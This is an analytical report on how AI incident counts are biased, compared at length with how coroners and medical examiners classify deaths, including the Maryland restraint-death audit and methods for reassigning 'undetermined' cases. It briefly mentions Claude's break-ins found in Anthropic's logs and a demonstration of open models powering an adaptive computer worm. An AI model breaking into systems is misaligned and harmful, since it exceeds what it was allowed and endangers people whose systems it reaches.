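In *Whose Risks Count?*, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that were linked to listed companies and compared with their filings. These companies are well known, but they also have enormous numbers of users, so the figure doesn't show how much of their share comes from press interest. Many other stories identify no company. The study classed 3,828 of its full set of 9,001 incidents as malicious use, and in 1,706 of these it could identify neither the supplier nor the deployer of the AI. A victim can tell a reporter that a scammer cloned a relative's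 voice, but is unlikely to know whose software did it. Incident rates for individual products will therefore miss much of the misuse.

Press attention also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. A shrinking share may mean that a problem is easing or that editors have lost interest in it. A theme's share can also shrink when its own coverage is steady but coverage of another theme grows.

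Whether AI incidents appear to be rising depends on whether one uses the number of reports or their share of AI news. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reports of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the whole of 2024. Yet the OECD notes on its monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by AI news removes some of the effect of the press's growing interest in AI, but it doesn't produce a rate of harm. More stories about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower the share even if no product became safer.

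Two problems affect any trend drawn from these databases. The OECD sorted its events with older machine-learning techniques before November 2024 and is still relabelling the early records, so part of any change around that date may come from the new method. Entries also appear late. Where *Whose Risks Count?* had both the date the harm began and the date in the database, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of cases had a gap of more than 485 days. If a researcher assigns incidents to the year the harm began, the count for the most recent year will therefore be too low.

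### Complaints, posts and surveys

Users know what they asked a chatbot and what they did afterwards, and reporters can learn this only from the users or the chat log. But users have few official places to report incidents. California and New York accept reports from the public, but only about incidents that meet very high thresholds, which bad medical advice from a chatbot would rarely meet. The OECD is developing a form that anyone could use to report an incident, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor.

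For now, most complaints enter the public record only if a journalist notices them. In November 2026 the monitor added an incident about Google's Pixel phones, where Gemini had replaced the company's older voice assistant. Users complained that Gemini failed at basic commands and sometimes called the emergency services by mistake. The entry describes the complaints as widespread, particularly in Taiwan, but gives no number. It adds one to the monitor's total regardless of how many people had the problem.

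Users can also post transcripts of their conversations, and the AI Incident Database accepts social media posts as submissions. A transcript is better evidence than a general complaint because it contains the chatbot's words. But the user chooses which part to show and may leave out earlier messages that provoked the reply. The developer could check the post against its log, but outsiders usually can't. Strange or frightening replies are also more likely to spread online than dull ones, so a count of posts would overrepresent unusual replies, as a count of news reports does. It could miss a more harmful error that attracted no attention, such as a wrong drug dose in an otherwise sensible answer.

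Surveys avoid this problem because researchers choose whom to ask. The surveys that Mengesha and colleagues cite are about use:

- 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information by December 2025, twice the share a year earlier.
- 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support in October 2025.
- 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions in spring 2025, and 12% used them for emotional support.

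Figures like these could improve the denominator of an incident rate, especially for products whose makers publish nothing, but they don't measure how many of these people were harmed.

A survey could ask about harm directly, but it would work best for common harms. If a harm is rare, people who say yes because they misread the question could outnumber the real victims. Surveys also miss people who have died, and they depend on respondents knowing that AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms common enough to detect across a whole population, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent.

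Researchers do not yet seem to have compared users' complaints about AI with news databases or developers' logs, the way they have compared compensation claims with injury logs. Until someone does, it is unknown what share of harmed users complain and what share of complaints a log would confirm. A developer could start by having outside reviewers read the conversations behind a random sample of complaints, with the users' permission.

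### When a public count sets a minimum

Despite these faults, public records include harms that companies leave out. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies almost never report their own incidents in filings. Allaham and colleagues point out that journalists are independent of the companies they cover and can report findings that conflict with corporate goals. They credit investigative reporters with helping to expose the Dutch benefits scandal. A user complaint or developer's log probably would not have revealed the full scandal.

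Mengesha and colleagues add that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. A list of separate, confirmed events can sensibly be used this way. If it shows that four people were harmed in 2025, the true number is at least four, and a company cannot claim that the harm never happens.

A count of entries is a safe minimum only if each entry is a separate harm. Duplicates inflate the 77 matching entries in the OECD's monitor, and a count of distressed users may inflate the 10,014 harms estimated from the AI Incident Database, so neither figure is a safe minimum. A minimum made up of unproven lawsuits also holds only if enough of the allegations are true.

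A valid minimum can also be too low to be useful, such as a count of four confirmed harms when an estimated 4 million replies were bad. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that at current levels of reporting, the minimum usually has little effect on their conclusions about trends. It is equally weak for comparing companies, because a developer with 30 confirmed incidents may be more dangerous than one with three, or may only be more popular or more famous.

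For harms that outsiders cannot see, the public count may be zero. Journalists could not have reported Claude's break-ins before Anthropic searched its logs.

Models that anyone can download and run make this harder, because the original developer can't observe how people use them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. If someone released one, the victims might report a cyberattack without knowing that AI was involved, and no developer would have a log to search. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore calls for incident reporting to cover everyone who supplies or deploys a system, including businesses that build agents on other companies' models.

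## Deaths classified by coroners and medical examiners

Maryland had twelve forensic pathologists, doctors who specialise in unexplained deaths, reclassify 87 deaths in custody that had occurred during or soon after physical restraint. The pathologists did not see the original classifications. They agreed that 48 of the deaths were homicides, but the state's medical examiners had classified only 12 of those 48 that way (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, 2025). AI incident counts mostly lack this kind of test.

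### Who decides how someone died

In the United States, a coroner or medical examiner handles deaths that are violent, sudden, drug-related or suspicious. Medical examiners are appointed by governments and are usually doctors, while most coroners are elected and often need no medical qualification. *The Political Economy of Death* counts 11 states that use only elected coroners, 21 that use only medical examiners and 18 that use both. Thirteen states require no training for elected coroners, and someone as young as 18 can hold the job, according to KFF Health News.

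Some certifiers have a second role that could affect their judgement. According to PBS's *Lobbying for an Accidental Death?*, Nebraska's coroners are often also county attorneys. In Orange County, California, the sheriff is also the coroner. A sheriff-coroner may have to classify a death that the sheriff's own deputies caused.

The certifier decides the cause of death, such as a gunshot wound, and the manner of death, which is natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. A 2002 guide from the National Association of Medical Examiners defines a homicide as a death from another person's volitional act "to cause fear, harm, or death". That other person need not have meant to kill, and the label does not imply a crime. Under the guide's "but-for" rule, a death is not natural if the victim would have survived without the injury, even if already seriously ill. But the guide states that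 there is often no right or wrong answer.

The National Center for Health Statistics then converts the wording of the certificate into standard international codes, mostly with software. Killings by police have their own code, "legal intervention", but a death gets that code only if the certificate mentions the police. *Fatal Police Violence by Race and State in the USA, 1980–2019*, published in The Lancet in 2021, compared the official figures with three databases that journalists and activists built largely from news reports. It estimated that police violence killed about 30,800 people from 1980 to 2018, and that the official statistics missed about 17,100 of them, or 55%. Most of these people would still have had death certificates, so their deaths appeared in the statistics under other causes.

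Deaths involving police force but no gunshot wound leave more room for judgement. *Mortality Classification for Deaths With Nonfirearm Force by Police, 2012-2021* found that certifiers labelled 71.5% of such deaths as something other than homicide. About half the records neither used the homicide label nor mentioned force. The 71.5% is not an error rate, because force may not have contributed to every death.

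### Suicides under elected and appointed officials

Families may press a certifier not to record a death as a suicide, and an elected coroner has more reason than an appointed official to please them. *The Role of Medicolegal Systems in Producing Geographic Variation in Suicide Rates* (Klugman, Condran and Wray, 2013) compared 2,788 counties using deaths from 1999 to 2002, adjusting for poverty, divorce, age, religion, gun ownership and other factors that might affect the true suicide rate.

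Counties with elected coroners recorded 4.66 suicides per 100,000 women, compared with 5.26 in otherwise similar counties with medical examiners. For men, the rates were 25.94 and 27.66. Klugman and colleagues then separated the effect of elections from that of medical training.

| Type of coroner | Women's suicide rate, compared with medical examiners | Men's suicide rate, compared with medical examiners |
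|---|---|---|
| Elected, need not be a doctor | 11% lower | 6% lower |
| Elected, must be a doctor | 14% lower | 13% lower |
| Appointed, need not be a doctor | 8% lower | 1% higher |
| Appointed, must be a doctor | 3% higher | 2% lower |

None of the differences for appointed coroners is statistically significant. Elected doctors recorded fewer suicides than other elected coroners, though they should have recorded more if a lack of training explained the low rates. But only about 4% of the counties with elected coroners required the coroner to be a doctor, and some of the other counties may have elected doctors anyway.

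Klugman and colleagues could not compare these rates with the true number of suicides. If elected coroners mislabel suicides, the missing cases should appear under other causes. The researchers found that elected coroners recorded about 0.56 more deaths from illness per 100,000 women, roughly the shortfall in suicides without guns. But illness kills about 1,000 in every 100,000 women, so a difference that small could easily be chance. Elected coroners also recorded fewer deaths from accidents other than car crashes and shootings, which suggests that their counties may differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

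### How Maryland re-labelled 87 deaths

David Fowler, Maryland's chief medical examiner from 2003 to 2019, testified in 2021 for the police officer accused of murdering George Floyd, saying that the manner of Floyd's death was undetermined. After the jury convicted the officer, more than 450 medical experts signed a letter calling for a review of deaths in custody during Fowler's tenure. Maryland's attorney general appointed a team of pathologists and social scientists to design the review.

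The team searched a list of 1,313 deaths in custody for terms such as "handcuff", "prone" and "police", and found 142 possible cases. The medical examiner's office could supply complete files for 136 of them, and the team added three cases from public databases. It then removed deaths without an autopsy and those clearly unrelated to restraint, which left 87. Because the team looked for deaths involving restraint, the results do not give an error rate for all of the office's work.

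Team members removed the original conclusions from each file, along with names and anything that could reveal race, such as hair colour. They put the autopsy photographs in a separate file because these showed the person's skin. Three of the 12 pathologists, including at least one from the United States and one from abroad, independently reviewed each case. They chose a cause and manner of death before opening the photographs, and could change their answers afterwards. They changed the manner of death in only nine of 255 reviews.

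All three reviewers initially agreed in 38 of the 87 cases. For the other 49, they met by video for half an hour to seek a consensus, which they reached in 36 cases.

| Medical examiners' label | Reviewers: homicide | Reviewers: accident | Reviewers: natural | Reviewers: undetermined | No consensus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Accident | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
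| Natural | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Undetermined | 29 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 11 | 59 |
| Total | 48 | 11 | 1 | 14 | 13 | 87 |

The reviewers confirmed all 12 of the original homicides and added 36. All three had independently chosen homicide in 30 cases, two and a half times the original number, so discussion alone does not explain the increase, though it may have led some reviewers to defer to a confident colleague.

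The reviewers also differed considerably from one another, so a single second opinion would have been a poor test. One reviewer called 82% of their cases homicides. Even the lowest rate, 31%, was more than twice the medical examiners' 14%.

The label matters to prosecutors, who are now reviewing 41 of the deaths. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's July 2026 announcement, *Office of the Attorney General Announces Process for Notifying Families*, describes all 41 as deaths that the audit determined should have been classified as homicides, but in five of them only two of the three reviewers thought so. The medical examiner's office has not changed any of the 41 certificates, according to the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review*, so the official count remains at 12.

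### Race and police restraint

The attorney general had asked the team to look for signs of bias in favour of the police or against particular racial groups.

| Group | Medical examiners: homicide | Reviewers: homicide | Reviewers' homicides that the medical examiners had labelled differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (24 deaths) | 7 (29%) | 16 (67%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Non-White (63 deaths) | 5 (8%) | 32 (51%) | 27 of 32 (84%) |
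| Restraint by police (68 deaths) | 5 (7%) | 35 (51%) | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| Restraint by others (19 deaths) | 7 (37%) | 13 (68%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

The medical examiners classified deaths as homicides far less often for non-White people than for White people. The reviewers did too, to a lesser degree, although they almost always decided without knowing the person's race, so the cases themselves probably differed. The last column is a fairer comparison because it covers only deaths that the reviewers agreed were homicides.

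By that measure, the evidence on race is suggestive but weak. The audit team calculated a 3.4% probability that a gap this large would arise by chance if race made no difference. Its method is approximate when numbers are this small, and Fisher's exact test gives about 7% for the same figures. The team also analysed race and police restraint separately. Police had restrained 83% of the non-White people and 67% of the White people, so part of the racial gap could reflect how the medical examiners treated police cases.

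The gap for police restraint is statistically stronger, with a p-value of about 0.01 on the exact test, but the reviewers knew who had applied the restraint. The team could not hide this without removing details relevant to the death, such as handcuffs. The difference might therefore come from medical examiners who favoured the police, reviewers who distrusted the police, or both. The team called the patterns "consistent with the possibility" of racial and pro-police bias, and the data do not support a much stronger claim.

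### An experiment on child deaths

Unlike an audit, an experiment can vary the information that classifiers receive. In *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) gave 133 participants the same medical facts about the death of a young child. Some read that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and others that the child was White and in the care of a grandmother. The first group was more likely to call the death a homicide. The paper also reports that, on Nevada death certificates for children under six, certifiers were more likely to choose homicide over accident if the child was Black.

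The profession reacted angrily. The journal received nine commentaries, three of which demanded that it retract the paper, and published 22 letters in all, according to Forensic Magazine's *Journal Editor Calls Out ‘Emotional’ Response to Controversial Study*. The National Association of Medical Examiners objected that the researchers had not used its procedure for obtaining a complete and unbiased sample, and had not limited the study to board-certified forensic pathologists. Dror replied that people with various qualifications decide the manner of death, and that certification does not protect anyone from bias, according to a sympathetic New Thinking article.

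These objections would matter more if the study had tried to estimate how common bias is across the profession. They matter less to the question of whether irrelevant information can influence experts at all, because participants with similar qualifications read each version. The bigger weakness is that the two versions differed in both race and caregiver. An examiner who believes boyfriends kill children more often than grandmothers do might treat the caregiver as evidence, and the experiment cannot separate that reasoning from racial bias. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, a later study, accepts that certifiers often need context to determine the manner of death, but warns that giving it too much or too little weight leads to errors.

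The experiment and the audit also found opposite racial differences. The participants were more likely to call a Black child's death a homicide, while Maryland's medical examiners were less likely to use that label for Black adults who had died under restraint. A researcher who used either result to correct homicide counts for race would make the other error worse.

Two of the Maryland audit's organisers and Fowler, the head of the audited office, had already taken part in the dispute over the experiment. Dror helped to design the audit but left before the reviews began, and his co-author Jeff Kukucka led its data collection and analysis. Fowler was one of the 23 people who signed Speth, Avedschmidt and colleagues' (2021) commentary on the experiment. The audit's design limited the effect of these ties because the organisers did not label any deaths themselves, though they did choose the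 cases.

### Pressure, training or a different convention

Maryland's medical examiners might have recorded so few homicides because they were close to the police, lacked training or resources, or used the word "homicide" differently.

A lack of training or resources explains little of the gap. The reviewers reached their 48 homicide classifications using the same incomplete files. In 75 of the 87 cases, at least one reviewer considered the information about how long the restraint lasted inadequate. The reviewers also praised the office for routinely obtaining specialist examinations of the heart and brain.

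The evidence for a difference in convention is much stronger. The medical examiners mentioned restraint in the cause of death in 40 cases but called only 12 deaths homicides, so in at least 28 cases they had noticed the restraint and still chose another label. Several reviewers remarked that the office tended to choose "undetermined" when restraint combined with drugs or disease and nobody could say how much each had contributed. Under the but-for rule, the relative contributions don't matter.

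The office also cited delirium or agitation in 42 cases, often as "excited delirium", a supposed state of extreme agitation that can kill by itself. It labelled 39 of these deaths undetermined and one a homicide, while the reviewers called 25 of them homicides. Part of the disagreement may be hindsight, because medical organisations have since rejected excited delirium as a cause of death and some of the main research on the dangers of restraint appeared after 2019. But the 2002 guide already contained the but-for rule before any of these people died.

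Conventions can also inflate a homicide count. *Accuracy of the national violent death reporting system* examined fatal shootings of children under 15 that were either self-inflicted or committed by another child under 15. The researchers judged 273 of these deaths to be unintentional, but death certificates recorded only 63% of those as accidents. A likely reason is that many certifiers call any death a homicide if another person fired the gun, even a small child who did not understand what it would do.

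A new written rule may not change what certifiers do. Until July 2018, coroners in England and Wales had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt before concluding that a death was suicide. The High Court then lowered the standard to the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The Office for National Statistics later found no significant change in the suicide rate as a result, and noted that recent increases had begun before the ruling. Some coroners may already have been using the lower standard. Analysts who assumed that the ruling had caused the increase would have corrected for an effect that the Office did not find.

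Maryland's medical examiners disagreed with the reviewers more often when police had applied the restraint, and convention alone doesn't easily explain why. The examiners cited delirium or agitation in 50% of police cases and 42% of the others, a difference too small to explain the gap. Closeness to the police is a plausible explanation, because the office relied on them for much of its information about how people had died. One reviewer suspected "a concerted effort to avoid the appearance of assigning blame to law enforcement". If so, the office's convention may itself have come from that relationship. But the reviewers' views of the police could also have contributed to the gap.

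Appointing the certifier doesn't remove this kind of pressure. Maryland's medical examiners were not elected, and the national study of deaths after police force found that non-homicide labels were widespread under every type of death investigation system. An appointed official may worry less about voters but still depend on the police for evidence.

### Applying the design to AI incidents

A similar audit could test whether an AI developer labels its own incidents fairly. The organisers would select conversations by their circumstances, such as any mention of an overdose, instead of using those the developer had logged as incidents. They would hide the developer's label from the reviewers and have each reviewer record a judgement before discussing the case.

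The most useful feature to copy is the Maryland team's comparison group of 19 deaths under restraint by people other than police, in which the medical examiners had less reason to protect anyone. An AI developer's staff could label a mixture of conversations from their own chatbot and competitors' products. If they missed more of the reviewers' incidents in their own product than in the others, that would be evidence of self-interest, but if they missed just as many in both, a strict definition would be a better explanation.

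Reviewers might recognise a chatbot from its style, just as Maryland's reviewers recognised police restraint from the handcuffs. The organisers could ask the reviewers to guess the product after labelling each conversation, then check whether the results differ when the guess is correct. The organisers would also need roughly 40 agreed incidents in each group, compared with Maryland's 32 and 16, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one for race (84% against 56%).

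An audit of existing files cannot find incidents that were never recorded. Maryland's team searched public databases for deaths missing from the official list, and an AI audit could similarly search lawsuits and news reports for missing incidents.

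## Undetermined, unknown and other: the effect of catch-all categories

Maryland's medical examiners labeled 59 of the 87 restraint deaths "undetermined". AI incident records also have catch-all categories, such as "unknown", "other" and "unclear". Some cases belong in these categories, but a shift in how often classifiers use them can change an incident rate as much as a shift in harm can.

### Three meanings of one label

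Suppose a man dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. If he deleted the conversations, the evidence is missing. If they survive and show that the chatbot encouraged suicide on some days but urged him to call a crisis line on others, the evidence conflicts. Sometimes the evidence is clear but no category fits, as when a form lists only "human" and "AI" as causes and a broken sensor caused the harm. More investigation might recover the deleted conversations, and a second reviewer could help with the conflicting ones. The sensor case only requires adding a suitable category to the form.

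Many catch-alls combine these meanings. In the US system for tracking violent deaths, the category "undetermined intent" covers both deaths for which investigators did not find enough evidence and deaths for which the evidence for one manner of death is "no more compelling than evidence indicating another", according to the edition of *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* covering 2021.

The AI Incident Database displays labels from a taxonomy of AI risks developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its "other" option for the cause covers causes that are neither human nor AI as well as ambiguous ones. Annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US think tank, kept "other" and "unclear" apart. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the sector is "other" for three incidents and "unclear" for one. The separate labels show that the list of sectors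 may be too short to classify the first three, and that classifying the fourth requires a better source.

With automated classifiers, a catch-all category can also mean a technical failure. The program that Mengesha and colleagues used to search the database can answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate". It also enters "indeterminate" if three attempts to get an answer from the language model fail, so a lost connection is recorded the same way as an ambiguous death.

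### Who gains from a vague label

If a company labels an incident "not caused by AI", a leaked log or a lawsuit could prove it wrong. The label "undetermined" is harder to disprove, because it means only that the evidence was insufficient, and it can keep the incident out of the count just as well. It may also spare staff an investigation or an argument with their managers.

*Persistent and extreme outliers in causes of death by state, 1999–2013* (Boscoe, 2015) uses the term "motivated misreporting" for cases in which a certifier has an incentive to be vague, and gives Maryland as an example. The state's chief medical examiner had said that many undetermined deaths could not be classified more specifically without legal input, although the medical decision about intent is separate from the legal one. Critics argued that this practice substantially lowered the official homicide rate. Between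 1999 and 2013, Maryland's rate of undetermined deaths was about six to seven times the national rate.

Maryland's drug deaths suggest that protecting the police was not the main reason. *Variable Classification of Drug-Intoxication Suicides across US States* (Rockett, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) cites figures showing that 85% of the state's drug deaths from 2008 to 2010 were classified as undetermined. Few of these deaths can have put a police officer at risk of blame. The office did not lack laboratory evidence either, since 98.6% of its certificates for drug deaths named a specific drug, compared with 75.1% nationally. These figures fit the office's general preference for "undetermined", which could still benefit the police in restraint cases even if the office treated those cases like any others.

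### What 40 undetermined reports do to a rate

Suppose a company receives 200 reports of harm. Its staff label 60 as AI-caused, 100 as not AI-caused and 40 as undetermined. If the company treats the undetermined reports as not AI-caused, the AI-caused share is 60 out of 200, or 30%. If it treats them as AI-caused, the share is 100 out of 200, or 50%. If it drops them, the share is 60 out of 160, or 37.5%.

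Dropping the undetermined cases assumes that AI caused the same share of them as of the other cases. That is unlikely if staff use that label for cases they would rather not attribute to their product. Whatever caused the undetermined cases, the true share must lie between 30% and 50% as long as the other 160 labels are correct. The gap between these bounds always equals the undetermined share, which here is 20 percentage points.

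Now suppose that AI causes more of the harm in the second year, but the staff are more reluctant to say so. They leave 20 of the 80 AI-caused cases undetermined in the first year and 40 of 90 in the second.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI-caused | 60 | 50 |
| Labelled not AI-caused | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled undetermined | 40 | 50 |
| True AI-caused share | 40% | 45% |
| Share if undetermined means no | 30% | 25% |
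| Share if undetermined cases are dropped | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Share if undetermined means yes | 50% | 50% |

The true share rises by five points, but none of the three calculations shows an increase. If the staff had kept labelling incidents as they did in the first year, the share labelled AI-caused would have risen from 30% to about 34%. The bounds contain the true share in both years, but they overlap too much to show whether it rose or fell.

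Russian officials classified 521,000 deaths between 2000 and 2011 as events of undetermined intent. *A method for reclassifying cause of death* (Andreev, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many of these were homicides. The official homicide rate for men fell by 62% from 2002 to 2011, but the corrected rate fell by only 51%. The share of male homicides classified as undetermined had grown from 30% to 46%, so the official figures exaggerated a real decline.

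A shrinking catch-all category has the opposite effect. Massachusetts recorded 2,762 undetermined deaths from 1999 to 2003, 950 in the next five years and 429 in the five after that, according to Boscoe. It is hard to believe that ambiguous deaths became 84% rarer in a decade. If officials began giving such deaths specific labels, the recorded number of accidents, suicides or homicides would have risen for that reason alone.

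### Suicides hidden among drug deaths

Professional guidance reserves "undetermined" for rare cases in which the evidence could support more than one manner of death. Yet Rockett and colleagues cite shares of drug deaths classified this way that range from 1% in Wyoming to 85% in Maryland, with 11 states below 5% and eight at 15% or more. The *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* report covering 2022 attributes such variation to differences in definitions, training and investigation practices, to decentralised offices and to subjective judgement. *Exploring coronial determination of intent for poisoning-related deaths in Australia, 2001–2013* also found large differences between jurisdictions.

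To record a suicide, a certifier must conclude that the person caused the death and intended to die. After an overdose, intent is often unclear. *Discerning suicide in drug intoxication deaths* compared suicides with undetermined deaths in 17 US states. The odds of a suicide label were 41 times higher for deaths by gunshot or hanging than for drug deaths, and 34 times higher if there was a suicide note. But investigators had documented a note, an earlier attempt or a mood disorder in less than a third of the suicides. When the method is ambiguous, many real suicides will lack the evidence that certifiers look for.

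Rockett and colleagues point to evidence that more of the missing suicides may be recorded as accidents than as undetermined deaths, because the accident category is so much larger. The national rates were 9.5 accidental drug deaths per 100,000 people and 1.0 undetermined. If one in ten of the accidental deaths was really a suicide, that would be almost as many deaths as the whole undetermined category. Bounds that vary only the undetermined cases would miss these suicides.

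A small catch-all category can mean that classifiers are too confident. For *Accidents and undetermined deaths*, eight experts reviewed death records from Norway, Sweden and Denmark using the same information as the national registers. They confirmed 69–78% of the registered accidents and moved 19–26% to "undetermined".

### Catch-all labels in AI records

The MIT labels in the AI Incident Database come from an automated classifier, and they contain very few catch-alls.

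| Field | Labelled "other" | Share of 988 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity that caused the incident | 8 | 0.8% |
| Timing, before or after deployment | 8 | 0.8% |
| Intent | 12 | 1.2% |

The classifier labelled 416 incidents intentional and 12 "other". The database includes untested allegations, so it would be surprising if intent were unclear in only 12 cases. Counting the "other" cases as unintentional puts the intentional share at 42.1%, and counting them as intentional puts it at 43.3%. This range is narrow because the classifier almost always picked a specific answer, and it doesn't account for the chance that the answer was wrong. MIT's *Incident overview*, which now puts the intentional share at about half, advises readers to treat such patterns as indicative.

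Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared 6,639 incidents with a ranking of the ten most important risks for applications built on large language models, published by the security nonprofit OWASP. The language models that classified the incidents never used the catch-all category. They voted that 2,394 incidents, or 36%, were "out of scope". Most of these were easy to understand but fell outside the ranking's subject. For example, a hiring tool that discriminates causes real harm, but it is not a security weakness in a language model.

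Another classifier in the study assigned every incident to one of the specific risks, but in a human-checked sample, about 38% of the incidents belonged to none of them. If only 62 of every 100 incidents belong in the specific categories, putting all 100 there makes the combined total 61% too high. Lambros and Wilson could correct for how often a classifier missed a category it sometimes used, but not for a category it never used. They found that the order of the risks barely changed, so the missing catch-all label affects the counts much more than the ranking.

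By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues instruct their program's model to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt, which makes it less likely to reject a real case. The program counts only full matches towards its lower estimate of harm and adds the uncertain ones to its upper estimate, so answering "indeterminate" more often mainly raises the upper estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues also classified trends, and labelled three of their five worked examples "unclassifiable". For cyberattacks on large financial firms, they used annual data from the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, but breaches at firms of unknown size rose from 648 to 892. The true number for large firms could have been anywhere from 117 to 765 in the first year and from 50 to 942 in the second. Someone who ignored the unknowns would report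 a 57% fall. Mengesha and colleagues thought the fall was probably noise and declined to name a trend.

The other two examples are wrongful arrests after facial recognition and investment scams that use deepfakes. For the scams, Mengesha and colleagues thought that harm and exposure were both probably rising, and that exposure was more likely to be rising faster, but the label does not show this. Their calculation also counts a simulated result as unclassifiable if exposure or harm per use changes by less than about 5%. A rate that had stayed the same, and that everyone could measure well, would therefore get the same label as one that nobody could measure, though a regulator would want to know the difference.

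Crash reports for automated vehicles need similar care, because the first report may reach the regulator before anyone knows how badly people were hurt. Suppose one operator reports injuries in 10 of its 100 crashes and "unknown" in five, while another reports injuries in eight of its 100 and "unknown" in 30. The second looks safer if unknowns are counted as uninjured, but its true injury share could be anywhere from 8% to 38%, compared with 10% to 15% for the first. Any ranking of companies by injuries should show each company's share of unknowns.

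### Reassigning the unclear cases

Bounds don't require assumptions about the unclear cases, but they are often too wide to help with a decision. Analysts who are willing to make such an assumption can estimate what those cases really were and narrow the range.

The simplest method is proportional reassignment, which divides the unclear cases in the same ratio as the clear ones. For the company with 200 reports, it would class 15 of the 40 undetermined cases as AI-caused. The total would be 75 out of 200, or 37.5%, the same rate as when the undetermined cases are dropped. The method is more convincing when applied within groups of similar cases. The review *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* describes how Buchanich and colleagues applied it separately for each US state and year to accidental overdoses with no named drug. They concluded that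 official figures for 1999 to 2015 could have missed about 70,000 opioid deaths.

*Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012* (Ruhm, 2016) used a statistical model for the same problem. In 2012, 75.8% of death certificates for drug poisoning named a specific drug, and 38.6% mentioned an opioid painkiller. Ruhm estimated how mentions of each drug varied with the share of a county's certificates that named a specific drug, adjusting for age, sex, race, education, region and other factors. He then used the model to predict what the certificates would have shown if all of them had named a specific drug.

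Ruhm's estimate was 54.3%, or 22,534 deaths involving opioid painkillers instead of the reported 16,007. Simple proportional reassignment gives 50.9%, or about 21,100 deaths. Both corrections are large, and choosing between them matters much less than correcting at all. Ruhm's estimate still depends on counties that name drugs being similar to those that don't, after the model adjusts for recorded differences.

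The choice of method mattered far more in Russia. Andreev and colleagues trained a model on deaths with a known cause, using ten details such as the type of injury, the place of death and whether the person was drunk. For each undetermined death, the model estimated the probabilities of accident, suicide and homicide. They could accept the most probable cause every time or only when its probability was high.

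| Method, for men's undetermined deaths in Russia | Share assigned to homicide |
|---|---|
| Same proportions as deaths with a known cause | 15% |
| Model, accepting guesses with a probability of at least 50% | 63% |
| Model, accepting guesses with a probability of at least 90% | 16% |
| Model, corrected for its known errors | 36% |

In the two middle rows, the deaths that the model could not classify are divided in the same proportions as those it could. The model correctly classified 84.5% of the deaths with a known cause that it was tested on, but it predicted 59% too many homicides. Part of the difficulty was that 47,000 men with head injuries, about half killed in accidents and half by homicide, had records too similar for the model to distinguish. One version classified nearly all of them as homicides and another nearly all as accidents.

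The 36% figure is the most credible of the four because it allows for these errors. But it depends on the model making the same errors on undetermined deaths as on the others. If officials put some deaths in the undetermined category because recording them as homicides would have been awkward, those cases may differ from recorded homicides in ways the data don't capture. An AI developer's undetermined incidents could have the same problem, and no model trained on the developer's other labels would reveal it.

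The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates causes of death worldwide, reassigns deaths on a much larger scale. Its researchers use the term "garbage codes" for causes that are of little use to public health, a phrase that *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data* traces to Murray and Lopez in 1996. Heart failure is one example, because it is a stage on the way to death and many diseases can lead to it. *Redistributing deaths by ill-defined and unspecified causes on cancer mortality in Brazil* gives the basic formula:

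corrected deaths from a disease = deaths certified as that disease + the sum, over all groups of garbage codes, of (deaths in the group × the proportion assigned to the disease)

If death certificates attribute 1,000 deaths to a cancer, and the study assigns it 20% of a group of 400 vaguely coded deaths, the corrected total is 1,080. Choosing the 20% is difficult. *Public health utility of cause of death data* explains that the researchers group related codes, list the plausible underlying causes and set the proportions separately by age, sex, place and year. They have four methods for this, including proportional reassignment and an analysis of the several causes listed on certificates. They calculate the uncertainty in each proportion but use it only in later modelling, not when reassigning the deaths.

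The proportions can differ widely between methods. According to *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data*, one earlier approach would move all heart-failure deaths among men aged 50 and over in developed countries to ischaemic heart disease, while the paper's own model moved 25%. Outsiders have also struggled to trace the effects of these reassignments. *Mortality from Alcoholic Cardiomyopathy* could not establish how many of the study's estimated deaths from that disease came from each garbage code, because the results by cause were unavailable. *Estimating cause-specific mortality in Madagascar* notes that most of the 2016 study's computer code was public, but not the full list of causes to which deaths under each garbage code could be reassigned. Its researchers had to build a simplified version of their own.

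### Recording why a case is unclear

Anyone who publishes reassigned AI incidents should avoid that problem by publishing the original labels, the proportions and the size of the catch-all next to the corrected rate. In *Injury Mortality Surveillance* (2025), CSTE, an association of US epidemiologists, tells analysts to check the share of unspecified codes, because heavy use of them can make the rates for specific causes look artificially low.

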